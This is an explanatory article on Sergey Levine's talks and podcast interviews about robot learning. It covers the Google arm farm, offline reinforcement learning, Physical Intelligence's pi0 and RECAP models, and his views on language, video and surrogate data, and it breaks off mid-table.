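# Sergey Levine's podcast interviews and talks on reinforcement learning, robotics and general AI

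## His early case for robots that learn by trial and error, 2017 to 2020

Sergey Levine is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on robots that learn their skills from data instead of following hand-written programs. Much of what he says in his many talks and podcast interviews bears on a wider argument about whether a machine can become generally intelligent by absorbing what people have written and filmed, or whether it has to act in the world and see what happens. According to the biography for his talk *Embodied Learning as a Path to Intelligent Machines*, he took his doctorate at Stanford in 2014 and joined the Berkeley faculty in autumn 2016. By then he was also a research scientist at Google. In 2024 he co-founded Physical Intelligence, which builds AI software to run on other companies' robots, so he stands to gain if investors and customers believe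 much of what he says about robotics. Citing Bloomberg, Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, reported that the company raised money at a valuation of $11.5 billion earlier in 2026 and by late October was discussing a valuation of about $20 billion.

### Two ways to teach a robot arm to grasp

To pick a stapler out of a bin of office clutter, a robot arm can be guided by images from an over-the-shoulder camera. Several times a second, a computer receives an image and must choose the arm's next movement. The rule it uses to choose a movement from an image is called the policy, and in Levine's work it is usually a neural network.

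In imitation learning, a robot learns its policy from a person. Someone steers the arm by remote control through many good grasps, the computer stores each image with the movement the person chose, and training adjusts the network until it reproduces those movements. This is convenient because nobody has to define success. But if the network drifts a centimetre to the left of where the person would have gone, the next image shows the gripper where no demonstrator ever put it. The network then has no example to copy, so it will probably make another, larger error.

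As a rough calculation, suppose the network has a 1% chance of erring at each step and never recovers, so every step after the first error is also bad. A ten-step grasp then contains about half a bad step on average, and a hundred-step task contains about 37. This is a pessimistic case, since real policies sometimes recover and demonstrators can record recoveries on purpose, but it explains why copying looks better on short tasks than on long ones.

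Reinforcement learning (RL) needs a reward in place of demonstrations: a number that scores each step. For grasping, the reward can be 1 if the arm ends up holding something and 0 otherwise. The arm makes attempts, and training shifts the policy towards whatever earned more. Formally, the aim is to find the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[ r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_T, a_T) ]

Here s is the situation at each step, a is the action the policy picks, r is the reward, and E is the average over everything that varies between attempts, such as how the objects lie. With the 0-or-1 reward, J is the probability that a grasp succeeds. Nobody needs to know the right movement in advance. The one-centimetre error to the left also matters less, because the training data come from the places the policy takes the arm, including by mistake. But the robot fails a great many grasps while learning, and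 it needs an automatic way to tell failure from success.

Levine was making the case for this second route by 2017. In the abstract of a seminar at Carnegie Mellon that spring, published as Robohub's *Sergey Levine* (2017), he argued that deep learning had transformed passive perception, such as recognising images and speech. But he said standard supervised learning (training on examples labelled with the right answer) did not extend easily to robots, because the right answers are hard to get. In a July interview on a machine-learning podcast, TWIML's *Deep Robotic Learning with Sergey Levine* (2017), he discussed how machines might learn complex skills on their own.

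He made this case most fully in July 2020, in *Sergey Levine*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He told Fridman that one can collect a dataset of correct motor commands and train on it, but "it just doesn't seem to work all that well". He also said that children don't learn this way, since no parent explains which muscles to fire to walk. He used "reinforcement learning" more loosely than the formula above, to mean any system that controls something and uses data to get better at it. Some of his best-known results count as RL only in this sense.

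### Google's arm farm

One of them is the grasping experiment usually known as Google's arm farm. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning and Large-Scale Data*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) ran between 6 and 14 robot arms at a time, each over its own metal bin. The arms made more than 800,000 grasp attempts in two months. In *Deep Learning for Robots*, a post on Google's research blog, Levine (2016) put this at about 3,000 robot-hours, which means each arm made an attempt every 13 or 14 seconds on average.

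People changed the objects in the bins and switched the machines on, but did no labelling. After each attempt, the software checked whether the fingers had stopped more than a centimetre apart, which meant something was between them. This check often missed thin objects, so the arm also dropped whatever it was holding, and the software compared pictures of the bin before and after the drop.

The arms began with random movements, which succeeded 10 to 30% of the time depending on the objects. Random grasps supplied about half the data. The other half came from arms running the latest version of the network, which the team updated four times along the way. (Levine's blog post describes a daily cycle of retraining, a rather tidier picture.)

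The network takes in the camera image and a proposed movement, and outputs the probability that the gripper will pick something up if it makes that movement and then closes its fingers. To choose a movement, the controller scores 64 random candidates, keeps the best six, draws 64 more from around those six, and stops after three rounds. It repeats this search two to five times a second while the arm moves. If closing the fingers without moving scores at least 90% as high as the best movement, the arm closes them. If closing them scores no more than half as high, the arm lifts the gripper to reposition it.

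Levine and colleagues tested the system on objects not used in training and compared it with three alternatives. In one test the arm removed objects from the bin without returning them, and in the other it put each one back.

| Method | Failures in first 30 grasps, objects removed | Failures in 100 grasps, objects put back |
|---|---|---|
| Random movements | 72.5% | 69% |
| Hand-designed system with a depth camera | 50.8% | 35% |
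| Learned network, one look and then a blind grasp | 33.7% | 43% |
| Learned network, correcting as it moves | 17.5% | 20% |

The methods in the last two rows used the same network design and training data, so the difference between them comes from watching the hand and correcting it, which roughly halved the failures. The comparison with the hand-designed system is weaker evidence because that system's camera sat about a metre from the table, too far to resolve small flat objects. Levine and colleagues note that many practical systems avoid this problem by putting a camera on the wrist.

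They also retrained the network on smaller portions of the data. With roughly the first eighth of the attempts, 47.5% of the first 30 grasps failed. That fell to 36.7% with a quarter, 25% with half and 17.5% with all of the data. The improvement may not be due only to the amount of data, because the later attempts were also longer and more often successful.

Strictly speaking, the training was supervised learning on labels that trial and error had produced. Levine and colleagues show that it is equivalent to RL if the arm makes a single movement and then closes its fingers. In that case, the network estimates what RL researchers call a Q-function, the total reward to expect after taking a given action in a given situation, and refitting it on fresh attempts is a standard RL algorithm. With several movements in a row, the equivalence also requires that going from A to B and then to C has the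 same result as going straight from A to C, which isn't true if the gripper nudges an object on the way. This assumption lets the method avoid the instability of algorithms that train a network on its own earlier estimates. But because the method ignores the effects of intermediate movements, it can't plan to push an object into a better position before grasping it.

Levine liked to talk about a result that nobody had programmed. The arms picked up hard objects with a finger on either side, but with sponges and tissues they pushed one finger into the middle and pinched. He discussed this with the robotics podcaster Audrow Nash in *Deep Learning in Robotics with Sergey Levine* (June 2017). It illustrates how trial and error can find strategies that a designer working from object shapes might miss. The skill was still narrow. Every training grasp took place over a flat surface, and Levine and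 colleagues expected the system to do poorly on shelves or in cubbyholes and not to transfer to a very different robot. They thought the best training data would eventually come from robots already doing useful work in varied places.

In 2020 Levine told Fridman that around 2016 he would probably have named grasping as the field's representative challenge, but that people had since become so good at it that he wasn't sure how much more they could learn from it.

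### Training perception and control together

Engineers had traditionally built robots in modules, with one to find the object, another to plan a path and a third to move the motors. Levine objected that each module then had to be good on its own, even in ways that made no difference to the task.

His example for Fridman was a robot that had to push a red trapezoid into a matching hole. The modular version first estimated the hole's position and then moved the arm there. The end-to-end version used a single network to turn camera pixels into motor torques. An error in judging height hardly matters, because the arm pushes down until it can go no further, but a sideways error ruins the attempt. When the network learns seeing and moving together, it can be less accurate about height and more accurate about sideways position, so the whole system does better even if each part is weaker.

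He compared this with how people catch a ball. Fielders adjust their running speed to keep the ball at the same place in their field of view, which brings them to where it lands. They don't estimate the ball's position, speed and air resistance and solve the equations, although in principle they could.

The research behind the trapezoid story dates from 2014, when Levine says roboticists found the idea "a little inflammatory". The published version, *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (Levine, Finn and colleagues, 2016), trained networks of 92,000 parameters, tiny by current standards, on real tasks such as screwing a cap onto a bottle. This was also a hybrid, in which a simple RL method worked out how to do the task along particular paths and the network then learned from those solutions by supervised learning. The tasks all needed close coordination between eye and hand, which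 is where joint training should help most, so the results don't show how far the advantage extends to long jobs with many separate stages.

### Minds, bodies and common sense

Fridman opened by asking how far the best robots lag behind people. Levine answered with an old Stanford video in which a prototype home robot, the PR1, tidies a living room and brings a beer to someone on the couch, with a person controlling it throughout. He argued that some money and engineering could almost close the gap between robot and human bodies, "but the intelligence gap, that one is very wide". The intelligence gap grows with the number of things that can vary. A rigidly programmed arm can outdo any human in a factory where everything has its place, but it can't cope with a kitchen. People can adapt to unfamiliar situations. Someone given a strange joystick for a robot arm and told their life depends on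 opening a door with it will muddle through.

This is strong evidence about tidying toys, but weaker evidence about jobs that depend on touch or nimble fingers, where the robot's hands might limit a human operator.

Levine saw machines' difficulty in adapting as a problem of common sense. He conceded that people bring what Fridman had called an "iceberg" of background knowledge to any new task, but thought they probably build most of it during their lives. He conjectured that common sense emerges from having to get things done in a particular world. An image-captioning system might label a person in a fur coat as a teddy bear, because its world consists of pixels and English sentences and it has never had to keep warm in winter.

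The example no longer holds, since current models can caption such pictures without ever having had bodies. The argument behind it holds up better. Much of common sense consists of knowing what would happen if you did something, such as knocking over the bottle on the table. Someone who acts on a mistaken belief about this soon finds out exactly where it was wrong. A large random sample of the world's data contains few such corrections. Levine did not claim to have shown this. When Fridman asked whether reading all of Wikipedia might be enough, Levine called it an open scientific problem and guessed that a learner can spend much of its time on whatever it likes, provided it regularly tries what it believes will work and checks the result.

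### Simulation and the bitter lesson

Simulators are one way to give robots the large amount of practice they need. Levine called simulation a very pragmatic tool but rejected it as a long-term answer. He argued that any component that people build by hand and that does not improve with data, such as a simulator, will eventually hold the system back. He added that anyone who expects simulators to suffice is in effect betting that it is easier to create a universe than a brain. He saw the same limit in self-play, in which programs improve by competing against copies of themselves. Self-play works for board games because the rules determine what happens after each move, which is not true of tasks in a kitchen.

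Grasping, his favourite problem, is some evidence against his view. In the same conversation he credited the progress in grasping to learning from real trial and error or from "exhaustive simulation", so a simulator had been good enough for at least one messy physical skill. But one solved task can't settle his claim, which was about where improvement eventually stops.

Fridman also asked about "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually outperform methods that build in human knowledge. Levine agreed with the broad idea but not with the conclusion that researchers can stop working on algorithms. He said they should work on general ones, and above all on ways for machines to collect their own experience, which is easy in a simulated board game but very hard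 anywhere else.

That shifts the lesson from computation to data, which matters because computing gets cheaper every year, but faster chips don't shorten the time a robot needs to collect data. A laboratory can gather 3,000 robot-hours sooner only by buying more robots. When Fridman called gathering so much real experience scary, Levine replied that seven billion people each have to do it at some point in their lives.

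Levine acknowledged the practical obstacles to this approach. A robot learning to wash dishes by trial and error will break them all and have nothing left to practise on, whereas a person who breaks one is more careful with the next. Rewards are also hard to provide. A robot learning to pour water needs some way to tell whether it has poured any, which may require a whole computer vision system. Textbook RL assumes these problems don't arise, and working in simulation hides them.

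His preferred remedy in 2020 was to waste less experience through offline RL, in which a robot learns from a fixed store of past attempts, its own or another system's, without any new trials during training. The store has no record of what happens after actions that nobody took. If no car in the data ever drove onto the pavement, a network's estimate of the outcome is close to arbitrary, and a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate may well choose the pavement. Levine's group therefore worked on methods that detect when an action looks unlike anything in the data and penalise the policy for relying on the estimate. Offline RL was also among the subjects of TWIML's *Advancements in Reinforcement Learning with Sergey Levine*, released in March 2020.

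He was optimistic because he considered this a problem of algorithms, which clever people can solve by thinking hard, without building anything. He thought the gap might close within a couple of years and that applications of RL would then grow very quickly. He and Fridman arrived at a recipe of about 99% old experience and 1% new. A robot would draw on everything it had done before, and when it came to a door with an unfamiliar lock, it would fiddle with the lock until it opened.

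## How he came to put prior knowledge before trial and error, 2021 to 2025

In 2020 Levine recommended offline RL mainly as a way to waste less of a robot's experience. In *Understanding the World Through Action* (2021), he made a much broader claim that relied on it. He argued that RL could become the general way to turn large amounts of unlabelled data into models that understand the world, including models that never control a robot.

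### The 2021 essay

Levine started from Sutton's bitter lesson and concluded that whatever limits a model's data will eventually limit the model. Hand labelling is one such limit. Language models avoid it because the next word in a text serves as the label. But somebody still had to choose next-word prediction as the training task, and computer vision researchers had to invent quite different tasks, such as telling whether two altered pictures came from the same original. Levine thought that inventing these tasks might be the next bottleneck.

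Levine argued that an AI system is useful because people use its output to make decisions, and those decisions change something. So a system should learn whatever helps it bring about changes, which is what RL trains it to do. But RL usually needs a hand-written reward for each task and enough new attempts to learn from.

Levine proposed replacing the hand-written reward with goals. The policy becomes π(a | s, g), where the action a depends on the situation s and a goal g, such as a picture of the cup on the shelf. Any situation in the data can serve as a goal, so the system can practise reaching all of them without anyone defining tasks. He proposed offline RL to address the shortage of data. He imagined a robot that spends its spare time setting itself goals and trying to reach them, and conceded that this might seem far-fetched for a commercial product. With offline RL, the robot could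 do only its chores and still "play" with its stored experience.

Levine concluded that a system able to bring about any outcome on request would need a causal understanding of its surroundings. This is plausible if "any outcome" is taken literally. But real systems reach only some outcomes in some situations, and they may do so through shortcuts that require little understanding. The essay includes no experiments that could distinguish causal understanding from such shortcuts. Levine also admitted that a reward for reaching goals might count as a human design, although he thought one could derive it from a more basic prediction problem.

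He also acknowledged that goal-reaching methods were often unstable and that some tasks can't be reduced to a goal. For example, a picture of a full soup bowl on the table can't show how quickly the bowl should get there or what to avoid on the way. Offline RL was also hard to tune, because it had no good equivalent of the held-out test data that other researchers use to choose their settings. According to TechTalks' *Reinforcement learning for the real world* (2022), he made the same case in a talk at NeurIPS 2021, a large machine-learning conference.

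### How offline RL combines recordings

The plan only works if a system can learn from a store of recordings how to do things that no single recording shows. Suppose one recording shows a robot moving a cup from the sink to the counter, and another shows it moving a cup from the counter to a shelf. Now someone wants the robot to move a cup from the sink to the shelf. Plain copying would need a recording of a demonstrator doing that, and none exists.

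Offline RL instead estimates the value V of each situation, meaning the best total reward available from there. Say the goal is the shelf, every movement costs one point, and each recording is a single movement. Then:

V(C) = 0

V(B) = −1 + V(C) = −1

V(A) = −1 + V(B) = −2

The last line combines the two recordings. In the first, the cup reached the counter but not the shelf, and the second supplies the value of having it there on the counter. Moving the cup to the counter is therefore a good first step, even though nobody demonstrated the whole trip.

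In practice the counter never looks exactly the same twice, so the network has to treat two different images as the same situation. A mistake in V(B) carries over into V(A), and such mistakes can build up in a long chain. The network's estimates are also unreliable for actions that nobody took.

Levine kept promoting the method. He discussed it in TWIML AI's *AI Trends 2023* (2023), where he also brought up negative results on offline RL from another researcher, whom commenters on TWIML AI identified as Sham Kakade. He discussed it again in March 2023 on *Generally Intelligent*, a podcast by the AI company Imbue, joking that a robot running ordinary RL in your home would break your window, your dishes and then itself, and spend the rest of its time sitting in the corner.

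He also explained to Imbue why his early experiments had used so little of what roboticists already knew. People kept asking why he didn't use existing methods for grasping or for calculating arm positions. He replied that you learn the value of a new design by taking it to an extreme, without "crutches" to make up for its weaknesses. Starting from nothing was therefore partly a way to run clean experiments. That doesn't make it the best way to build a useful robot, and his later change of mind was largely about how to build one.

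### One model for many robots

In the same interview Levine said that robots should eventually be able to collect data far more cheaply than people can, and that datasets were small more for economic reasons than scientific ones. One cheap remedy was to pool the data that laboratories already had. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023), a project that included Levine, combined 60 datasets from 34 labs, with more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot.

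They did little to adjust for the differences between the robots. The experiments used data from nine kinds of arm. The model received camera images and a written instruction, and produced seven numbers for the position, rotation and grip of the hand. The same seven numbers could cause quite different motions on two robots.

Levine described the project in Automated's *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (2026). He and his colleagues asked 33 other labs for data, trained a joint model and sent it to a few of those labs to try. On average, its success rate was 50% better than that of each lab's own system. This surprised him because researchers who have worked on one problem for a while have usually tuned their system heavily. He said the result was a big part of the reason for starting Physical Intelligence.

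Both of his numbers match the paper, but the 50% applies more narrowly than his account suggests. It is the average relative gain over five tests in which the lab had only a small dataset, and the joint model won four of them. Where a lab had plenty of data, the same joint model did worse than an identical network trained on that lab's data alone. It scored 27% against 40% at Stanford, 27% against 30% at Berkeley and 73% against 92% at Google. O'Neill and colleagues concluded that the network, with 35 million parameters, was too small to absorb so much variety. A joint model with 55 billion parameters scored 50%, 30% and 91%, so it beat the small single-lab network at Stanford and about matched it at Berkeley and Google. All of these tests used kinds of robot that were in the training data.

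The large model began as a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and produces text. Its makers trained it on material from the web before giving it any robot data. O'Neill and colleagues varied this training method and ran two more tests on a Google robot. One covered skills that appeared only in data from a different robot, the WidowX. The other used unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings.

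| Parameters | Trained on web data first? | Robot data | Skills from the other robot | Unfamiliar objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 billion | Yes | Google robot only | 27.3% | 62% |
| 55 billion | Yes | All | 75.8% | 61% |
| 55 billion | Yes | All except the WidowX set | 42.8% | 54% |
| 5 billion | Yes | All | 48.7% | 47% |
| 5 billion | No | All | 0% | 1% |

Data from other robots nearly tripled the first score but did not improve the second. The last two rows differ only in whether the network was first trained on web data, and without that training the robot could do almost nothing. This is the best evidence in the paper for the value of what Levine now calls prior knowledge, meaning whatever a model has learned before it starts to practise. The result applies to big networks, though. Five billion parameters is a lot to train on robot data alone, and the arm farm's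 network had learned to grasp from scratch.

### How π0 works

Physical Intelligence used the same approach for π0, its first general-purpose model. Levine explained the design in TWIML AI's *π0* (2025), recorded when the company was releasing the model's code. π0 is a vision-language-action model, a vision-language model adapted to output robot movements. The company started from Gemma, an open model from Google, and attached a second module called the action expert. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (September 2025), Levine offered the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a "fanciful" analogy, comparing the vision encoder and action expert added to a language model to a small visual cortex and a small motor cortex.

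The action expert exists because text is poorly suited to representing movement. The large model in *Open X-Embodiment* output movements as strings of whole numbers, with 256 possible values for each direction, and the robots in that project received between 3 and 10 commands a second. According to Physical Intelligence, π0 can output up to 50 commands a second, with values that vary continuously.

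It produces them by flow matching, a relative of the method behind image generators. During training, the computer takes a recorded burst of movement a and some random noise ω, and mixes them:

x = ηa + (1 − η)ω

Here η is a number between 0 and 1, so x ranges from pure noise to the true movement. The network receives x, the camera images and the instruction, and learns to predict the difference between the noise and the movement. When the robot runs, it starts from pure noise and removes the predicted difference a little at a time until a usable movement is left. If people sometimes pass a cup on the left and sometimes on the right, a network that directly predicts one best movement can average the two and hit the cup. Starting from random noise lets the network produce a movement that passes the cup on one side.

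All of this was imitation learning from demonstrations that people gave by remote control. The model trained first on data from a broad mixture of robots and tasks, including *Open X-Embodiment*, and then on a smaller set of high-quality demonstrations for particular jobs.

Copying demonstrations worked better than Levine's remarks in 2020 suggested it would. In late 2024 he watched a laundry robot pull two shirts out of a hamper at once and assumed the attempt was over. The robot untangled them, put one back and folded the other. He told Patel that nobody had expected this. In a 2026 interview on The Peterman Pod he added that, with some investigation, you could trace the behaviour to a piece of training data. The behaviour can have been unexpected and still have come from the training data, which weakens the old objection that a copying robot cannot recover from its first mistake. If the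 demonstrations are varied enough, they already include many of the mistakes and ways to correct them.

### Why he wasn't using RL

Patel reminded Levine that in lectures a few years earlier he had called RL better than imitation for robots in many cases, and asked why his company's models used only imitation. "The key here is prior knowledge," Levine answered. A learner that knows nothing about a task takes far too long to learn from its own attempts, so the company was using demonstrations to build a foundation, and practice would come later. He pointed out that language models had developed in the same order, with next-word prediction first and RL afterwards.

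He used the example of children, who need a very long time to learn basic things such as writing. In 2020 he had used children to make nearly the opposite point, that they learn to walk without anyone telling them which muscles to fire. The remarks are compatible, but his emphasis moved from the possibility of learning from scratch to how long it takes.

He was more openly self-critical on The Peterman Pod, when asked what advice he would give his younger self. He said he had once shared a common view in robot learning, that robots should perhaps learn from scratch because people do. The arm farm "basically worked", but it turned out to be a poor stepping stone to more complex skills. He had also doubted that language was of much use to robots, because monkeys do impressive things without it. He had missed that monkeys get their prior knowledge in other ways, for instance by watching other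 monkeys. A robot with no prior knowledge faces a harder problem than any animal does, like a person assembling IKEA furniture who has never come across furniture. He advised taking prior knowledge more seriously, though he was "still a big fan" of learning through experience.

The arm farm alone is weak evidence for this, since a system built for one narrow skill might not have led to further progress even with a network that had more prior knowledge. *Open X-Embodiment* supports him more directly, because it compares results with and without web data.

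The change was only partial. In 2020, Levine already wanted about 99% of a robot's experience to have been collected earlier, but he was thinking mostly of what robots had done themselves. By 2025, much of the prior knowledge came from the web and from people controlling the robots.

### π∗0.6 and the return of practice

Two months after the Patel interview, the company returned to RL. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, including Levine, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model that first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and then practises particular jobs. The method, called RECAP, begins with the robot attempting a job while a person records whether each attempt succeeds. Sometimes an operator also takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.

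A second, smaller network then learns to estimate how far the robot is from finishing. Each step costs one point and a failed attempt carries a large penalty, so for attempts that succeed, the value V is minus the number of steps left. From this comes the advantage of an action, a measure of whether it went better than expected:

advantage = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(after them) − V(before them)

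Suppose the estimate is 100 steps remaining, and ten steps later it is 80. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, because the estimate fell by 20 in ten steps. If the robot had dropped the cup, the advantage would be negative.

The computer tags each recorded action as better or worse, according to whether its advantage clears a threshold set for the task. Corrections by a person always count as better. The main model then trains on everything, good and bad, with the tag as an extra input, and when the robot goes to work it is simply set to "better". By Bayes' rule this amounts to

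π(a | s, better) ∝ π(a | s) × P(better | s, a)

The new policy is the old mixture of behaviour with more weight on whatever tended to work. An action that nobody in the data took has a π(a | s) of about zero and stays there, so the method largely avoids trusting wild estimates about untried actions. For the same reason, it seldom discovers anything very new. Amin and colleagues say that their robots explore mainly through randomness in the policy and human corrections.

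Strictly speaking, the model still learns by copying, with labels supplied by trial and error, as the arm farm's network did. *ExToken* (2026), a paper by other researchers, nonetheless classes RECAP as offline RL, as do RECAP's inventors. RECAP makes only limited use of the A-to-C trick. Its value network learns from how whole attempts turned out, so it estimates the average result of past behaviour from each situation. That average can be well below what the best combination of recorded pieces would achieve. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a more classic estimator would be better in principle, but say they chose theirs because it was simple and reliable.

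They tested the model on a pair of arms with simple two-fingered grippers, which folded laundry, assembled and labelled cardboard boxes, and made double espressos on a commercial machine. Their main measure was throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. After practising on the job, the model more than doubled its throughput on espresso and on the harder laundry task, which they scored on button-up shirts, and its failures fell by about half. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the harder laundry.

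Operators had corrected some of the attempts, so these gains don't all come from the robot's own practice. Two smaller experiments left the corrections out. In one, with T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts raised throughput by 50%. In the other, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often got it wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time.

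A few hundred attempts at folding a shirt is far fewer than the 800,000 the arm farm needed to learn to pick things up, as one would expect from Levine's argument about prior knowledge. But the robot had already learned to fold shirts from hours of human demonstrations, and practice made it faster and more dependable. People still had to judge each attempt and reset the scene afterwards.

The best-known demonstration was a 13-hour run at the espresso machine. Levine said on The Peterman Pod that the robot spilled coffee grounds a few times and wiped them up with a cloth. It made the movements by itself, he explained, but a person updated its instructions about every five minutes. That person was meant only to order drinks, as a customer in a café would, but someone also had to tell the robot to clean up before the next drink.

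## What he says language and video models lack, 2025 and 2026

Much of π0's prior knowledge came from text and images on the web. In June 2025 Levine published *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, an essay about what a machine can and can't learn from text.

### Copying the results of human thinking

Levine suggested that people learn about the world by living in it, and that their writing preserves some of what they worked out. A language model may copy those results without acquiring the process that produced them. He described this as "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". If he is right, the success of next-word prediction doesn't show that the mind learns in a similar way. Some might draw that conclusion because next-word prediction is a simple way to train a system and produces many of the abilities of a human mind. Scientists tend to trust a theory that is simple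 and predicts a lot, such as Hooke's law for springs.

He thought this also explained why video prediction hadn't produced as much understanding as text prediction, even though footage of someone pouring tea contains far more physical detail than a sentence about it. In his view, a video model has to do the hard part itself, whereas people had already done it for the language models.

In Plato's allegory of the cave, prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. A team at MIT has used the same allegory to make a more encouraging argument. According to Quanta Magazine, the team's "Platonic representation hypothesis" holds that very different models, such as language and vision models, are converging on a shared picture of the world because text and images are both shadows of the same things.

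Both claims could be true, since a model could copy an accurate representation of the world from people and still be unable to build one from its own observations. The MIT hypothesis concerns how accurate the representation is, while Levine was mostly asking whether the machine can make a new one. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) challenges Levine more directly. It argues that language may be key to both more general AI and central aspects of human intelligence. If so, text is more than a record of what people have thought, and learning from it is less of a shortcut than Levine suggests.

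### Why video is harder to learn from

Levine gave Patel a more concrete version that September. If you pointed a camera out of the window and tried to predict everything it would record, you could study crowd psychology to predict the pedestrians, or water molecules and ice particles to predict the clouds. You could spend decades on the clouds and never get to the pedestrians. Text doesn't have this problem, he said, because its writer has already reduced the scene to "those bits that we as humans care about".

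As a simplification, suppose training penalizes a model equally for every pixel it gets wrong, and a cup's handle takes up 500 of an image's million pixels. Getting the whole handle wrong affects only 0.05% of the score, however much the handle matters to someone picking up the cup. Modern video generators work with compressed images, which helps, but the compression doesn't depend on what anyone wants to do with the cup either.

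People who focused on video have run into the same difficulty. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, told James Manyika that he had focused on video because "if we can do video, we can do everything", but that learning from it had turned out to be much harder than learning from text (LeCun and Manyika, 2026).

Levine thought robots could avoid this problem, because a robot has a job to do and can ignore whatever doesn't affect that job. He pointed to psychology experiments in which people doing a task fail to see irrelevant things right in front of them. He also imagined someone who watches recordings of sport for a year and only then learns that they will have to play tennis. They would have learned far more from the recordings if they had known at the start. He conceded that having a goal was no "silver bullet".

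An experiment from late 2026 supports part of this. In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied world-action models, which learn to predict both upcoming video and the movements that go with it. They trained one model only to predict video, using 1,000 hours of footage from head-mounted cameras. A second model also learned to predict the wearers' hand movements for about half of the footage. Both then learned from the same robot demonstrations and attempted simulated tasks with two robot arms. In unfamiliar scenes, the video-only model succeeded 13% of the time and the other 34.8%. Further training on the footage hardly improved the video-only model, but the other kept getting better.

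Video prediction became much more useful once the model also had to account for a person's actions. But the model had no goal while it learned from those actions. Levine's focusing effect may therefore need only a record of purposeful action, which is much easier to obtain than a robot that pursues goals.

### What he credits to language models

In 2020 Levine conjectured that common sense comes from having to get things done. In 2025 he told Patel that language models and vision-language models could supply a useful amount of it. If a model is shown a sign warning of a slippery floor and asked what will happen if someone walks there, it will make a reasonable guess, even though it has never fallen over. He said that five years earlier the field had basically no idea how to do this.

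He also argued that language models do more than retrieve what they have read. One of his students liked to point out that a language model can write a recipe in the International Phonetic Alphabet, the script that dictionaries use to show pronunciation. Levine said no model could have seen such a recipe, since people use the script only for single words. (Linguists do transcribe whole passages in it, which slightly weakens the example.) The model has combined what it learned about recipes with what it learned about the script. Levine thinks many surprising abilities of large models arise this way, and he expects robots to combine movements similarly if their training data are varied enough.

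He sees signs of this in robots' mistakes. On The Peterman Pod he described a robot that was supposed to put away kitchen utensils. When it couldn't open the drawer, it opened the oven next to it and began putting the utensils in there. The robot had evidently learned something general about containers, but not that utensils don't belong in an oven.

Video models may be starting to do similar things. *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation* (2025) treats their early success on such puzzles as another victory for scaling. That success counts against Levine's remark to Patel that video models had not yet shown a deep understanding they could use for anything except making more images and videos. It doesn't show that video alone is enough, because the paper acknowledges that language has contaminated the models' training data.

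### Why surrogate data might stop helping

Robot data is scarce. Levine told Patel he estimated that his company had 10 to 100 times less of it than the data people use to train models on images and text. Many researchers therefore turn to surrogate data, such as simulations, videos of people, or recordings from handheld grippers. Levine criticised this approach in another essay, *Sporks of AGI*, named after the utensil meant to work as both a spoon and a fork.

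Suppose a robot with a two-fingered gripper learns from videos of human hands. Someone must first decide how the two correspond, for instance by treating the gap between thumb and forefinger as the opening of the gripper. The videos then help only with behaviour that both can perform. They can show a person rolling a pen between their fingers, but the robot can't copy it. Even where the abilities do overlap, the model has to apply what it learned from one to the other. In effect, it is learning two policies:

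π(a | s, human) and π(a | s, robot)

If the images show whether a hand or a gripper is doing the task, a powerful network can learn a separate policy for each, and training on one may not improve the other. A weaker network may blend the two, which is what the researchers want. Levine concluded that the useful overlap shrinks as models get better at telling surrogate data from real robot data. Researchers can hide the difference, for example by editing the hands out of the videos, but he compared this to lobotomising the model, since the ability to notice subtle differences is also what makes it good. He recommended using surrogate data to supplement real robot data, not to replace it.

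Some of his readers were unconvinced. One called the argument close to a tautology, since the best thing to train on is the thing itself. The interesting question, this reader said, was how much of it a robot needs, given that tennis players develop most of their skill in drills. Another suspected that simulators might improve faster than the models' ability to detect them, and suggested training on more and more synthetic data to see whether performance really fell. A third pointed out that a human hand is a better stand-in for a five-fingered robot hand than a two-fingered gripper is. Levine replied good-humouredly to the first that quite a few readers had found the article obvious, half of them thinking it obviously right "and the other half that it was obviously wrong". He didn't say how much real experience a robot needs, and he had no number for Patel either.

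Patel also asked why robots couldn't learn in simulators as pilots do. Levine answered that pilots know they will be responsible for a few hundred passengers, so they practise whatever will help them fly a real aircraft. A model trained on a mixture of simulated and real data, he said, just has two things to master. He compared it to someone who has tried to get good at a flying game and is then put in a real cockpit.

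His view of simulation had softened since 2020, though, when he objected to simulators because people build them by hand. He now thought the best simulator would probably be a powerful model that had learned from the world, so his earlier objection would mostly not apply. Such a model could be used to rehearse skills and compare actions, but any new information about the world would still have to come from outside the model. He advised researchers to get good at using real data first, after which the model would be better able to use everything else.

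### Human video after robot data

*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this advice. The researchers, who included Levine, came from Physical Intelligence and Georgia Tech. They started from π0.5, a successor to π0, and recorded 14 hours of people doing chores with cameras on their heads and wrists. They used software to track the people's hands, then trained the model on the recordings as if a person were one more type of robot. Half of the final training data came from people and half from robots doing the most similar task.

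Each test involved something that appeared only in the human recordings. The table's first two rows give success rates, the third gives a score for putting objects in the right place, and the last gives the percentage of eggs sorted correctly.

| Task | Seen only in human recordings | Robot data only | Robot and human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The home | 32 | 71 |
| Tidying the top of a dresser | The home | 25 | 50 |
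| Clearing a table | Some of the objects | 53 | 63 |
| Putting eggs in two cartons | Sorting them by colour | 57 | 78 |

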